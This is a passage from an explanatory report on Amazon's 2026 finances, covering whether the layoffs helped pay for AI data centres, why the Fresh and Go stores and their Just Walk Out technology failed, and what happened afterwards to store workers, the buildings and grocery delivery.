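| Third quarter 2026 | $28.1 billion | 13.9% | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Operating income is a better guide than net income here, because Amazon's stake in the AI company Anthropic has greatly increased its net income. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, warned that second-quarter earnings included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from investments. Amazon cannot spend a gain in the estimated value of its shares in another company unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

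Profits and free cash flow can move in opposite directions because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Amazon buys $50 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, its free cash flow falls by $50 billion when it pays for them. Its profit falls by $10 billion a year for five years, as it records the cost in yearly portions called depreciation.

In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow was $37.6 billion higher than in the previous 12 months, but its capital spending was $94.8 billion higher. Amazon attributed the increase in capital spending mainly to artificial intelligence. Savings of $7.5 billion would have covered about 8 percent of that increase.

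Some of the capital spending is for things other than AI. Amazon's annual report says most of its spending on technology infrastructure supports AWS, but total capital spending also includes warehouses and delivery facilities. The plan for 2026 also includes robots and satellites, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). The savings would therefore be a somewhat larger share of AI spending than of the $220 billion total.

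Free cash flow also leaves out some of Amazon's spending on AI, because buying shares in other companies does not count as capital spending. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI shares, twice the assumed yearly savings from the layoffs, and agreed to invest up to $35 billion more.

### Whether the cuts pay for data centres

Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work, was one of the experts who linked the layoffs to the cost of data centres. He told Nickelsburg that large technology companies were under "a lot of pressure" to make cuts because of their investments. He was less sure that AI was already replacing employees.

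The timing of Amazon's spending plans fits this argument. According to an AI-written summary in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), management expected capital spending of about $125 billion in 2025 and more in 2026. So when executives announced the October layoffs, they knew spending would keep rising. The pressure on cash was recent, unlike any surplus of staff from pandemic hiring.

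The assumed savings from the layoffs are small compared with Amazon's planned spending. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, which Jassy said was mainly because memory chips cost more. The increase was more than two and a half times the assumed yearly savings from cutting 30,000 roles. If Amazon could absorb it without another large layoff, it probably did not need the earlier layoffs to go ahead with its data centres.

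Amazon raised far more money by borrowing. It took on $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026 and a total of $67.0 billion in the first half of the year. It also had $123.0 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, up from $101.2 billion a year earlier.

Amazon also had customers waiting for the new capacity. At the end of March 2026, it had about $364 billion of contracted work still to deliver, mostly at AWS. Jassy told investors that even $220 billion of spending would not create enough capacity to meet the year's demand. Orders of that size gave Amazon good reason to build the data centres whether or not it cut office jobs.

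But comparing one year of savings with one year of construction understates the savings, because Amazon pays for a building once and saves money on a cut role every year. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, savings of $7.5 billion a year would cover the interest on $150 billion of debt. Interest on the $67.0 billion that Amazon borrowed in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.4 billion a year, less than half of the savings, although Amazon must also repay the principal.

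Amazon's depreciation and similar costs rose by $16.6 billion to $75.2 billion in the year to June 2026. Savings of $7.5 billion would also offset about 45 percent of that increase. The comparison is rough, because these costs cover warehouses, leased property and video content as well as AI equipment.

At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, partly because of the pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to its costs that year, the same as employing 5,600 people at $250,000 each.

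An executive who wanted to protect profit margins while AI costs rose would have had a reason to cut office jobs, even though the savings could not build many data centres. This financial explanation is more plausible than the idea that Amazon needed the salaries to pay for construction. Its limit is that depreciation will keep rising as Amazon adds equipment, while the savings from a particular layoff do not grow much.

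Amazon may also have wanted to show investors that it was controlling costs. A layoff can do that even if the savings don't pay for the data centres. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reported that the shares initially fell 5 percent after the third-quarter results. Investors were worried about AI spending and weaker growth in advertising. But the shares fell a year after the October round, so the fall is evidence that investor pressure exists, not that it caused the cuts.

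The accounts cannot show what Amazon's executives intended. Amazon could have reported the same severance charge and savings whether it wanted to remove management layers or offset the cost of servers. The figures are therefore consistent with Jassy's denial of a financial motive, but also with a decision to spend less on staff and more on equipment.

### What raised the operating margin

Amazon's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, reached a record 13.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7 percent a year earlier. The earlier quarter included $4.3 billion of severance and legal costs. Without those, its margin would have been 12.0 percent, so the underlying increase was 1.9 percentage points.

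The growth of AWS explains much of the rise in Amazon's operating margin. AWS earned 38.7 cents of operating income per dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, while the rest of Amazon earned 6.6 cents. AWS grew from 18 to 23 percent of sales, which would have raised the company's margin even if neither part had become more efficient. This shift added between 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on how much of the 2025 severance charge belonged to AWS.

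The layoffs could still have noticeably raised the margin. Savings of $7.5 billion a year are about $1.9 billion a quarter, or 0.9 percent of third-quarter sales. If the savings were that large, they and the growth of AWS would together have raised the margin by more than 1.9 points, so other changes, probably including higher depreciation, must have lowered it.

The earlier date of Prime Day in 2026 also complicates the comparison. Amazon estimated that the change reduced third-quarter sales growth by about four percentage points. With fewer retail sales in the quarter, AWS made up a larger share of total sales, which raised the margin without any reduction in costs.

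The individual expense lines give only limited evidence of the layoffs' effect on costs. General and administrative costs fell 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while sales rose 17 percent. But these costs had also fallen in 2024 and 2025, and most people laid off in the January round were still on the payroll during that quarter. Technology and infrastructure costs rose 29 percent. That line combines engineers' pay with depreciation, rent and electricity, so the cost of new data centres could hide a fall in payroll.

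A new US accounting standard will require companies to break down these expenses in more detail, including what they spend on employees. It will first apply to Amazon's annual report for 2027. Applying it to earlier years is optional, so Amazon may never have to publish comparable payroll figures from before the layoffs.

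## How the Go and Fresh stores worked and why they closed

Amazon said it was closing its Fresh and Go stores because it had not yet created "a truly distinctive customer experience with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. Jassy had named the same two problems three years earlier, when he stopped opening Fresh stores. The checkout-free technology that made the Go stores famous is still in use, mostly in shops that other companies run.

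### How Just Walk Out bills a shopper

Amazon calls the technology Just Walk Out. Shoppers take what they want and leave, and the system charges them without a cashier or a scanner. According to Amazon, engineers first map the store, usually with lasers, which helps limit the number of cameras and the hardware cost.

A shopper typically enters through a gate by scanning a credit card, a phone code or their palm. The system links that payment method to a temporary numeric code, which it uses to track the shopper until they leave. Amazon says that returning shoppers get a new code and that the system collects no biometric information. Several people can enter on one card and receive a single bill. Gérard Medioni, who led the scientists behind the system, recalled a bus party of 90 people shopping on one card, according to Amazon's guide to the technology.

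Ceiling cameras record where each person is standing and where their hands are relative to the shelves. If somebody takes off a jacket, the system updates its record of how they look. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* explains that the system also uses the store map and a product catalogue. Cameras alone can miss small items such as chewing gum, so some shelves have weight sensors.

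Suppose two shoppers reach towards a shelf of gum and its weight sensor records a drop of 30 grams. If each packet weighs 15 grams, two packets have gone, but the sensor can't show who took them. If the cameras show that only one shopper touched the gum, the software adds both packets to that shopper's virtual cart, its running list of what they have taken. If the shopper puts one back, the software removes it. If a third person blocked the cameras' view, the software has to estimate who took the gum.

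The system charges shoppers after they leave. Digital receipts used to arrive a few minutes to a few hours later, according to Fortune (2024), and the delay was a nuisance after a big shop.

In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, said that the software estimates a confidence level for each event and that staff may verify an event if the level falls below a threshold. Staff also review some cases close to the threshold to find out what lowered the confidence level.

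The 2018 version of Amazon's software analysed sensor data in sequence and could be slow to reach an answer when something blocked a camera, while a 2024 version analyses all the data at once, according to Convenience Store News' *Amazon Unveils Next Evolution of Just Walk Out Technology*. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes a newer version that uses only cameras and, according to the company, performs at least as well as the one with shelf sensors. Removing those sensors could make new stores cheaper to equip.

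### The dispute over staff in India

In April 2024, many articles and social media posts gave the impression that people in India had been watching shoppers on video and working out their bills. These accounts drew on a report Theo Wayt had written for the technology news site The Information almost a year earlier.

Wayt explained in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that his original finding was narrower. He had reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and videos to train the software and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged that staff did both kinds of work.

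He had also reported that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50, according to Retail Insight Network. One sale could need several reviews, and some reviews may have been for training, so staff did not necessarily check 70 percent of bills.

Amazon replied that its associates "don’t watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Kumar told Del Rey that 700 "sounds high". He said Amazon had labelled a significant portion of early transactions in its large stores to train the software, but not while it was producing receipts. He said staff checked a small share of receipts but would not give a figure.

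Jon Jenkins, another Amazon executive, went further, saying that claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis", according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*. That is too sweeping, since Amazon had already acknowledged some human involvement and Kumar described it in detail. But Wayt's account does not support the popular story of live surveillance either. Receipts may have been slow because people sometimes checked recordings, though slow software could also have caused the delay.

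The system saved less labour when more sales needed human review. If each review took three minutes (an assumed figure), the reported 2022 rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would require 35 hours of work, and the target rate of 50 would require two and a half. A cashier who spent three minutes on each customer would need 50 hours. Amazon would therefore have moved much of the cashier's work to cheaper staff elsewhere at the 2022 rate, and eliminated nearly all of it at the target rate.

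### Amazon's own stores from 2015 to 2026

Bezos said in 2012 that he would open physical stores only with "a truly differentiated idea". Amazon opened its first shop, a bookstore in Seattle, in November 2015, but Go was his best-known attempt at such an idea. He first considered making Go a larger grocery store, but rejected that plan after touring a mock-up because customers would have to queue while staff weighed meat and vegetables. The first Go store, a small convenience shop at Amazon's headquarters, opened to the public in January 2018.

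Bezos envisioned thousands of Go stores in American cities. In September 2018, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering opening as many as 3,000 by 2021 (Engadget, *Amazon could open 3,000 cashierless Go stores by 2021*, 2018). At its peak, Amazon had about 1 percent of that number. GeekWire puts the peak at 26 stores, but counts from early 2023 are slightly higher. Supermarket News found 28 on Amazon's website, and CNN (2023) reported that Amazon would close eight and keep 21, for a total of 29.

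In 2020 Amazon returned to larger shops, opening a Go Grocery store in Seattle and the first Fresh supermarkets. It started a British chain of checkout-free Fresh shops in 2021 and dropped the Go Grocery brand in 2022.

| Brand | What it sold | Stores shortly before closure | Closure announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Books | Books | 24 | March 2022 |
| Amazon 4-star | Products popular on the website | 33 | March 2022 |
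| Mall kiosks | Mainly electronics | 9 | March 2022 |
| Amazon Style | Clothes and shoes | 2 | 2023 |
| Amazon Fresh, Britain | Groceries | 19 | September 2025 |
| Amazon Fresh, United States | Groceries | 57 | January 2026 |
| Amazon Go | Snacks and prepared meals | 15 | January 2026 |

The first three counts come from Soper (2022), in *Amazon, the killer of bookstores*. Soper thought the decision was abrupt because Amazon had been planning 16 more 4-star shops. Amazon said at the time that it would concentrate on groceries, the new Style shops and Just Walk Out. The count of Style shops comes from Warehouse Automation's *Amazon sees brick-and-mortar sales rise, online sales dip in Q4*.

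Amazon confirmed to Axios that the final counts were 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores (*Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods*). *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores* (Wahba, 2026) lists 58 Fresh and 14 Go stores, also a total of 72.

Fresh expanded quickly at first, from 24 American stores in March 2022 to 44 in February 2023. But by December 2022 at least seven newly built stores stood empty, according to a report in The Information that GeekWire cited. In February 2023 Jassy halted the expansion while Amazon worked out how to make the stores more distinctive and improve their economics, C-Store Dive reported. Amazon also recorded a $720 million write-down for the previous quarter, most of it on Fresh and Go.

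Jassy said at the time that he saw "some encouraging signs" and that Amazon would expand once it found "that equation", according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Temporarily Halts Brick-and-Mortar Grocery Expansion Amid Overall Sales Growth*. He told the Financial Times that he hoped Amazon would have a format in 2023 that it wanted to "go big on", according to Fox Business' *Amazon to double down on grocery business despite recent setbacks*. Amazon never announced such a format, and its 2026 closure statement again mentioned "encouraging signals".

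Amazon tried several times to reduce costs before it closed the stores. In March 2023 it said it would close eight Go stores in Seattle, New York and San Francisco. That July it cut hundreds of "zone leads", who managed sections of Fresh stores, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2023). It later resumed opening Fresh stores, but the two American chains had 72 stores in total at the end, the same number as in February 2023.

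### Whether the equipment cost too much

The first Go store needed more than $1 million of hardware, according to the Bloomberg report. At that price, equipping 3,000 stores would have cost more than $3 billion, not counting rent, food or staff. The hardware cost per store probably fell later, but Wayt's 2023 article in The Information, *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*, reported that the Just Walk Out team was still struggling to control costs and attract other large retailers.

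Just Walk Out is a particular problem for large supermarkets because its cost rises with floor area. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from the 28 American Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores that used it. It offered Dash Carts instead, shopping trolleys that identify items and show a running total. Kumar told Del Rey that carts would always be cheaper, because a store needs more of them only when it has more shoppers.

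He gave other reasons for the change. People doing a weekly shop want to see what they are spending and whether their coupons have worked, but Just Walk Out could not show them this until they got the receipt. Fresh was changing its layouts and products, and each change required retraining the software.

Jenkins told Forrester that Amazon judged possible sites by "net margin per square foot", which favours small shops with high prices. For example, $1 million of equipment spread over five years costs $200,000 a year. If a stadium stand keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it needs about $333,000 of extra sales a year to cover the equipment. A supermarket that keeps 25 cents needs $800,000, or $8 million if it is ten times the size and its equipment costs ten times as much. These margins are invented for illustration, and savings on cashiers would lower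 all three sales figures.

Equipment cost is therefore a good explanation for why Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its supermarkets, but it doesn't explain their closure well. The American Fresh stores stayed open for another 21 months without the system, and Amazon still did not want to expand the chain.

The Go stores kept the system until the end, so its cost may have contributed more to their closure than to that of the Fresh stores. But other businesses were adopting it for small shops, and the number of locations they ran with it grew from about 140 in April 2024 to more than 360 in January 2026. Amazon says the first such store at Lumen Field, a Seattle stadium, increased sales per game by 112 percent. Amazon chose that example to sell the product, but the growth in locations is evidence that some businesses found the system worth paying for.

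Go's locations were also a handicap. The shops sold quick meals to office workers, many of whom began working from home in 2020. Soper (2023), in *Amazon's cost-cutting binge claims another casualty*, called the format a victim of the pandemic for that reason. But Amazon's own office staff had been back five days a week for a year when it announced it would close the original Go store at its headquarters, so a lack of commuters explains that closure less convincingly. Amazon may not have wanted to keep one store from a chain it was abandoning.

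### Merchandise and atmosphere

Neil Saunders, managing director of the research firm GlobalData, told Axios that neither chain "delivered clear differentiation for shoppers". He told Wahba that the stores lacked the merchandising and presentation that make people want to visit. Brittain Ladd, a supply chain consultant who worked at Amazon from 2014 to 2017, told GeekWire that a Go store felt like "what happens when the world ends and only robots are left". He blamed a retail culture built around efficiency and technology.

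Ladd left Amazon before the first Go store opened to the public, and both men were explaining a failure that had already happened. But evidence from 2023 supports their explanations. Jassy said that year that Fresh needed to stand out more. Pamela Riemenschneider, an editor at a produce trade publication, also found many products out of stock when she visited Go stores in San Francisco and Seattle that year, according to Produce Blue Book's *Amazon brick and mortar restructuring continues*. Those shortages would have made the stores' fast exit less useful to shoppers.

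Some people also disliked the technology. Fortune reported that the entry gates put shoppers off and that some felt Amazon had turned the shop into a vending machine. The Spoon, a food technology site, argued that leaving without paying felt wrong and that a quick self-checkout would have been enough. The stadium results suggest people mind the technology less when they are in a hurry.

Amazon's earlier shops are better evidence for Saunders's view, because they failed to stand out even without ceiling cameras. Soper compared the first bookstore to a small Barnes & Noble without the coffee, and the 4-star shops to Brookstone, a chain that had sold a similar mix of gadgets for decades. These brands sold very different products, so the difficulties of selling groceries cannot explain all the failures.

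Whole Foods, which Amazon bought, has done better than the store chains Amazon created itself. Amazon says Whole Foods' sales have grown by more than 40 percent since 2017. That is only about 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, but Amazon is still opening Whole Foods stores.

### Rivals and delivery

Fresh also had to win customers from much larger chains. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush Securities told clients that Amazon had struggled to displace established grocers, particularly in perishable food, and pointed to the thousands of stores that Walmart, Kroger and others had. City AM's *Amazon Fresh to close all UK stores* gave a similar explanation for the British closures, naming Tesco and Sainsbury's as the larger rivals.

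Small grocery chains are at a disadvantage because they spread fixed costs over fewer stores. If a regional food warehouse hypothetically costs $20 million a year to run, a grocer with 200 stores nearby pays $100,000 per store, while one with 20 stores pays $1 million. Amazon could have lowered its cost per store by building more Fresh stores, but it did not want to expand until the existing ones worked better.

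Competition can explain only part of Fresh's failure, because Whole Foods faces many of the same rivals. Whole Foods already had loyal customers and a clear speciality in organic food when Amazon bought it. Strong rivals mattered more to Fresh because shoppers had little reason to leave their usual supermarket for it.

Jason Goldberg, chief commerce strategy officer at the advertising group Publicis, saw the closures as a change in how Amazon pursued grocery customers, arguing that it had worked out how to win them through same-day delivery from its warehouses. Wedbush agreed that delivery suited Amazon better than competing store by store. Amazon gave a similar reason in Britain, citing "very substantial growth opportunities in online delivery", according to Chain Store Age.

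Signs of this preference appeared before the American closures. On the October 2025 earnings call, Mahaney asked Jassy whether Amazon still needed Fresh stores when online groceries were doing so well. Jassy replied that Amazon would "continue to experiment with various formats" and spoke much more warmly about same-day delivery, GeekWire reported.

Delivery explains the timing of the closures more than the stores' problems. Amazon added perishable food to its same-day service in 2025, two years after it had stopped expanding Fresh. By January 2026 it had a promising alternative and less reason to keep trying to fix the shops. It evidently still sees a need for physical stores, since it plans more than 100 new Whole Foods stores and has approval for a 230,000-square-foot supercentre near Chicago.

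### How much the stores mattered to Amazon

Sucharita Kodali, a retail analyst at Forrester, told GeekWire that Amazon's shops were "fringe experiments", like putting $100 into a Kickstarter campaign for a company of its size. The journalist Brad Stone, by contrast, called the Go project "one of the most quixotic and expensive bets in the company’s history" in his 2021 book *Amazon Unbound*.

Sales figures support Kodali's view. Amazon's physical stores sold $5.7 billion of goods in the third quarter of 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360. That was 2 percent more than a year earlier, even though the Fresh and Go stores had since closed. If sales at the remaining stores grew by 5 percent (an assumed rate), the closed stores had contributed about $160 million a quarter, or about 3 percent of the earlier physical-store total. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Amazon's total sales.

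Such small chains could not have held down Amazon's total store sales by much. In February 2026, according to Retail Dive, Saunders said that lacklustre store sales helped to explain the exit, since Whole Foods was doing reasonably well. On the estimate above, even a 20 percent fall in sales at Fresh and Go would have lowered growth in total store sales by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The write-downs were more significant, at least at first. The $720 million charge for store closures cut Amazon's operating income in the fourth quarter of 2022 by about a fifth, from about $3.4 billion to $2.7 billion. Three years later, the $610 million of impairments cut quarterly operating income by little more than 2 percent. Kodali's comparison therefore fits Amazon in 2026 better than in early 2023, and it explains why closing the stores was easy but not why they failed.

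### Whether the closures and the layoffs share a cause

Amazon announced the closures one day before the January round of layoffs, and some reporters treated the two as one event. In the version of its story that KSL published as *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency*, Reuters wrote that Amazon "began the corporate job cuts on Tuesday" by announcing the closures. GeekWire called both part of a "broader reset", along with the end of Amazon's palm-payment service, Amazon One.

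Amazon gave mostly different reasons for the layoffs and the store closures. Galetti wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, while the closure statement was about customers and the economics of the shops. In his April 2026 letter, Jassy presented Fresh as one of several attempts to find "the right economic solution" for groceries.

The other explanations for the layoffs don't explain the store closures much better. AI had not taken over the work of the Fresh staff, and Amazon had removed its most ambitious automation from the Fresh stores in 2024. Closing the stores may have saved money that Amazon could spend on data centres, but the company was also planning to spend more on other stores.

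Pandemic-era expansion is the explanation that best fits the store closures, since Amazon launched Fresh in 2020 and was soon building more stores than it wanted to open. But this was already a problem three years before the January 2026 layoffs, so it connects the stores mainly with the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Jassy paused Fresh's expansion within weeks of announcing 18,000 job cuts, and Soper described the Go closures in March 2023 as part of the same cost-cutting.

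The store closures and the layoffs were probably linked only modestly. Amazon recorded the write-down of the stores and the severance charge in the same quarter, so executives were probably reviewing both during the same months. They were also cancelling other projects that had disappointed them, such as big-budget games. A year earlier, Amazon had put Jason Buechel, the head of Whole Foods, in charge of Fresh and Go too, which gave him an obvious opportunity to combine the three chains' offices.

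The closures directly caused some of the 16,000 job cuts in January, as Wahba reported, but Amazon has not said how many. Most of the affected employees Reuters identified worked in units such as AWS, Alexa, Prime Video and advertising, which had little to do with running supermarkets.

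## What followed the store closures

State layoff notices show that Amazon's closure of its Fresh and Go stores affected more than 9,300 store workers, in addition to the 30,000 corporate jobs it cut. By December 2026 Amazon was opening new Whole Foods stores and converting some former Fresh sites, but most of the figures it had given for its grocery business were too vague to measure progress against.

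### When the stores shut

The last day of business outside California was 1 February 2026, five days after Amazon announced the closures. According to the Elk Grove Citizen (2026), California law requires stores to stay open for 45 days after a public closure announcement, in this case until 13 March. A reporter from the Citrus Heights Sentinel (2026) visited a store near Sacramento that day and found it already closed to customers.

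Store workers were due to remain employed after the stores closed, until 27 April in Virginia and 28 April in the other states. Letters to local officials on Long Island, obtained by Newsday, show that Amazon would pay workers there until 28 April, about 12 weeks after their stores had shut. Some news outlets, including the radio station Magic 98.3 (2026), mistakenly gave 28 April as the stores' closing date.

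### How many store workers lost their jobs

The American Bazaar reported that Amazon did not say how many store workers the closures would affect. Amazon's notices in eight states cover a total of 9,323 workers.

| State | Stores covered | Workers affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 22 Fresh | 3,855 |
| Illinois | 10 Fresh | 1,545 |
| Pennsylvania | 6 Fresh | 983 |
| New Jersey | 4 Fresh | 798 |
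| Maryland | 5 Fresh | 742 |
| Virginia | 5 Fresh | 691 |
| Washington | 3 Fresh, 8 Go | 401 |
| New York | 2 Fresh | 308 |
| Total | 57 Fresh, 8 Go | 9,323 |

The California and Maryland figures are sums of the counts for individual stores in official lists from the California Employment Development Department and the Maryland Department of Labor (2026). The Illinois total comes from *Amazon Fresh cuts 1,545 Illinois jobs in January* (2026), a summary of state data by the Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Layoff Tracker, an unofficial database, lists the Illinois notices by store. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers* (2026) gives a count for each of the six Pennsylvania stores.

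New Jersey's filings covered 871 Amazon workers, 798 of them in the three counties that had Fresh stores. The other 73 were probably office staff. Of those, 44 were in Hudson County, which includes Jersey City, where Amazon had cut corporate jobs in October.

The notices cover all 57 Fresh stores but only eight of the 15 Go stores. Three of the other seven Go stores were in downtown Chicago, according to the Daily Herald's *Amazon Fresh grocery store closures include 10 in the suburbs*, and the rest were probably in New York. GeekWire reported that the Go stores in Washington had 4 to 17 workers each. If the seven stores missing from the notices were similar in size, they would add 28 to 119 people, for a total of roughly 9,350 to 9,450.

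New York's figure is the least certain. The letters reported in Newsday list 164 workers at one store and 144 at the other, but the Newsweek article in the Miami Herald cites state filings that list 44 job losses at one Long Island site and 71 at another. If those filings refer to the same two stores, using their figures instead would lower the national total by 193, or about 2 percent.

### Why these workers are not part of the 30,000

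Amazon reported the store workers to the states separately from the corporate roles that make up the 30,000. California's list shows the stores as closures, with notices dated 28 January, and the offices as layoffs, with notices dated a day later. Together, the two groups come to about 39,300 affected jobs. That is a fair total for the whole restructuring, but it can't be compared with the 350,000 corporate employees.

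Amazon's main explanation for the corporate cuts, too many layers of management, also hardly applies to the store workers. Of the 691 people in Amazon's letter to Virginia, 508 were retail store associates, 159 were food production associates, and only 24 had "manager" or its abbreviation in their titles, about one for every 28 associates.

### What Amazon offered them

Amazon said it was trying to find the workers other jobs in the company, including in its warehouses and delivery sites. Those who chose to leave would receive a severance package, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Amazon to close physical 'Go' and 'Fresh' grocery stores*. In the Virginia letter, Amazon promised only to give "eligible" employees information about severance "as applicable" and did not state any amounts.

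The workers in Virginia got at least 90 days' notice, 30 more than federal law requires. They could transfer within Amazon but had no right to take the job of a colleague with less seniority. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the Fresh layoffs also mentions 90 days to look for another role, but that offer comes from Galetti's memo about the corporate cuts. The notice period gave store workers about as much time to look.

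The notices do not record how many workers transferred. Given the high turnover in its warehouses, Amazon probably had vacancies for many of the workers, so the number who left the company could be well below 9,300.

### What became of the buildings

Some of the stores were nearly new. The one in Citrus Heights had opened in November 2024, and one in Philadelphia's Northern Liberties area had opened in the summer of 2025 after years of construction.

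Amazon said in January that it would turn "various locations" into Whole Foods stores, but gave no number or timetable. It did not answer questions about whether it would convert any Philadelphia-area stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *All Amazon Fresh stores, including six in the Philly area, are closing*.

Local reporters have since identified at least two conversions. Parrish (2026), in *Former Amazon Fresh supermarket on Long Island to become Whole Foods*, reported in August that the Oceanside store would become a Whole Foods. Woolsey (2026), in *Whole Foods replacing shuttered Amazon Fresh in Fairfax City*, reported on 2 December that Amazon had confirmed the same plan for a store of about 30,000 square feet in Fairfax City, Virginia. That building was still vacant ten months after Fresh closed. The 124 people who worked there were due to lose their jobs in April, and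 Amazon had told the state it expected the job losses to be permanent.

Other grocers are taking some of the space. A Japanese chain will open its first Seattle store in the former Fresh building on Aurora Avenue, according to KIRO 7's *Japanese grocer to open first Seattle store* (2026). Amazon had rented a site in Havertown, Pennsylvania, for six years without opening a shop. The landlord used the Fresh closures to end the lease, and the organic grocer Sprouts plans to open there in early 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

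The closures mattered most where Fresh was the only supermarket nearby. In Seattle's Central District, the nearest major grocery store is now a 10-minute bus ride or a 30-minute walk away, according to GeekWire. More than 30 people queued outside the Fresh store there during its half-price closing sale. Some shoppers told GeekWire that the store had usually been quiet and that shoplifting was common.

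### New Whole Foods stores

Amazon plans to open more than 100 Whole Foods stores "over the next few years". It would take 72 of these to match the number of Fresh and Go stores it closed. Amazon did not say in its announcement whether converted Fresh stores count towards the 100.

If "the next few years" means four years, Amazon has to open about two stores a month. The schedule for late 2026 is close to that. Whole Foods Market (2026) planned to open its 40th Florida store, in Bradenton, on 5 November, a store in Midlothian, Virginia, on 19 November, and its 41st Florida store, in Valrico, on 16 December. A large Los Angeles store due on 11 November does not add to the total because it replaces an existing store next door.

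Three new stores in six weeks are too few to estimate the rate for the whole year. Supermarkets also take a long time to plan and build, so Amazon had probably chosen these sites before it closed Fresh. The openings show that Whole Foods is growing, but not that the closures sped up its growth.

Amazon also promised five more Whole Foods Market Daily Shops by the end of 2026, which would double their number to ten. These are small stores that sell prepared meals, coffee and a limited range of groceries. One of the five was due to open in Brooklyn on 26 February, according to Whole Foods Market (2026). At 7,888 square feet, it is about a quarter of the size of the Fairfax Fresh store. A Daily Shop announced in May for Philadelphia may open too late to be one of the five, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported only that it would open sometime in the next two years.

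Whole Foods ran an earlier chain of small stores, 365 by Whole Foods Market, which Amazon dropped in early 2019, according to REBusinessOnline's *Amazon to Close Go and Fresh Physical Stores*.

### The large store near Chicago

A week before it announced the closures, Amazon won approval to build a store in Orland Park, Illinois, that would sell groceries, household goods and general merchandise. At 230,000 square feet, it would be more than seven times the size of the Fairfax Fresh store. Amazon called the format a concept it was "exploring".

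A store of that size could stand out more than Fresh did by stocking more of the products Amazon sells online, but it would also compete directly with Walmart.

Amazon is testing a cheaper way to offer more products at a Whole Foods in Plymouth Meeting, Pennsylvania. Since November 2025, customers there have been able to order extra products digitally while they shop. An automated storeroom at the back of the store packs the orders within minutes.

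### What the delivery figures show

In January 2026 Amazon offered same-day delivery of fresh food in about 2,300 American cities and towns, up from roughly 1,000 the previous summer, according to Chain Drug Review. Amazon said its sales of perishable food through this service had grown 40-fold since January 2025, but it did not give the starting figure.

Without that starting figure, a 40-fold increase could describe a very small business or a large one. The table applies the increase to three invented starting points. The last column compares each result with Amazon's total grocery sales, which the company puts at more than $150 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a month.

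| Monthly sales in January 2025 | Monthly sales after 40-fold growth | Share of all Amazon grocery sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $40 million | 0.3% |
| $10 million | $400 million | 3.2% |
| $50 million | $2 billion | 16% |

Sales probably started low, because Amazon says it introduced perishables into the same-day service in 2025. Much of the growth must also have come from expanding to more places. If Amazon had begun with 100 towns (another invented figure) and expanded to 2,300, the number of towns would have grown 23-fold and average sales per town only about 1.7-fold.

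The 40-fold figure is still evidence that sales rose quickly and that people bought fresh food when Amazon offered it. It does not show whether the deliveries made money or how many customers had switched from another Amazon grocery service. It also cannot include people who turned to delivery because their Fresh store had closed, since Amazon published it on the day it announced the closures. Amazon updated the announcement on 12 May but did not change the figure.

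Amazon also said that where the service was available, nine of the ten most-ordered items were fresh groceries. A household might order bananas every week but rarely buy a television, so bananas could top that list while bringing in much less revenue.

Amazon Now, which promises delivery in about 30 minutes or less, is the closest replacement for the Go stores. Amazon compares the service to a convenience store. It began testing Amazon Now in parts of Philadelphia and Seattle in December 2025 and later said it was available in several cities. Amazon has to pay someone to deliver each order, an expense it didn't have when customers shopped at Go stores, so the service could be popular and still lose money.

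In Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026, Jassy named grocery among several newer businesses that were "progressing encouragingly", but gave no figure to support this. Amazon had also reported "encouraging signals" from the Fresh and Go stores when it announced their closure.

### Amazon's rank among grocers

In January, Amazon described itself as one of the top three grocers in the United States, with more than $150 billion in annual gross sales, according to Nosh's *Amazon Closes Fresh, Go Stores to Focus on Grocery Delivery* (2026). In the version of its announcement updated in May, Amazon calls itself the second largest and gives the same sales figure. It does not explain the new rank or name a source for it.

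The two claims are compatible, since the second largest grocer is also in the top three. The rank depends on what counts as a grocery, and Amazon's total appears to include household essentials as well as food. Most of the sales must be online, because Amazon's physical stores sell only about $23 billion a year at the rate of their third-quarter sales in 2026, or 15 percent of the $150 billion total.

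### What became of the technology

When Amazon announced the closures, more than 360 third-party locations in five countries were using Just Walk Out. Amazon says the system cut waiting times in one hospital cafeteria from 25 minutes to three. The company had also installed it in break rooms at more than 40 of its North American warehouses and planned many more in 2026. Those break rooms are a practical use for the system but not evidence of demand from paying customers.

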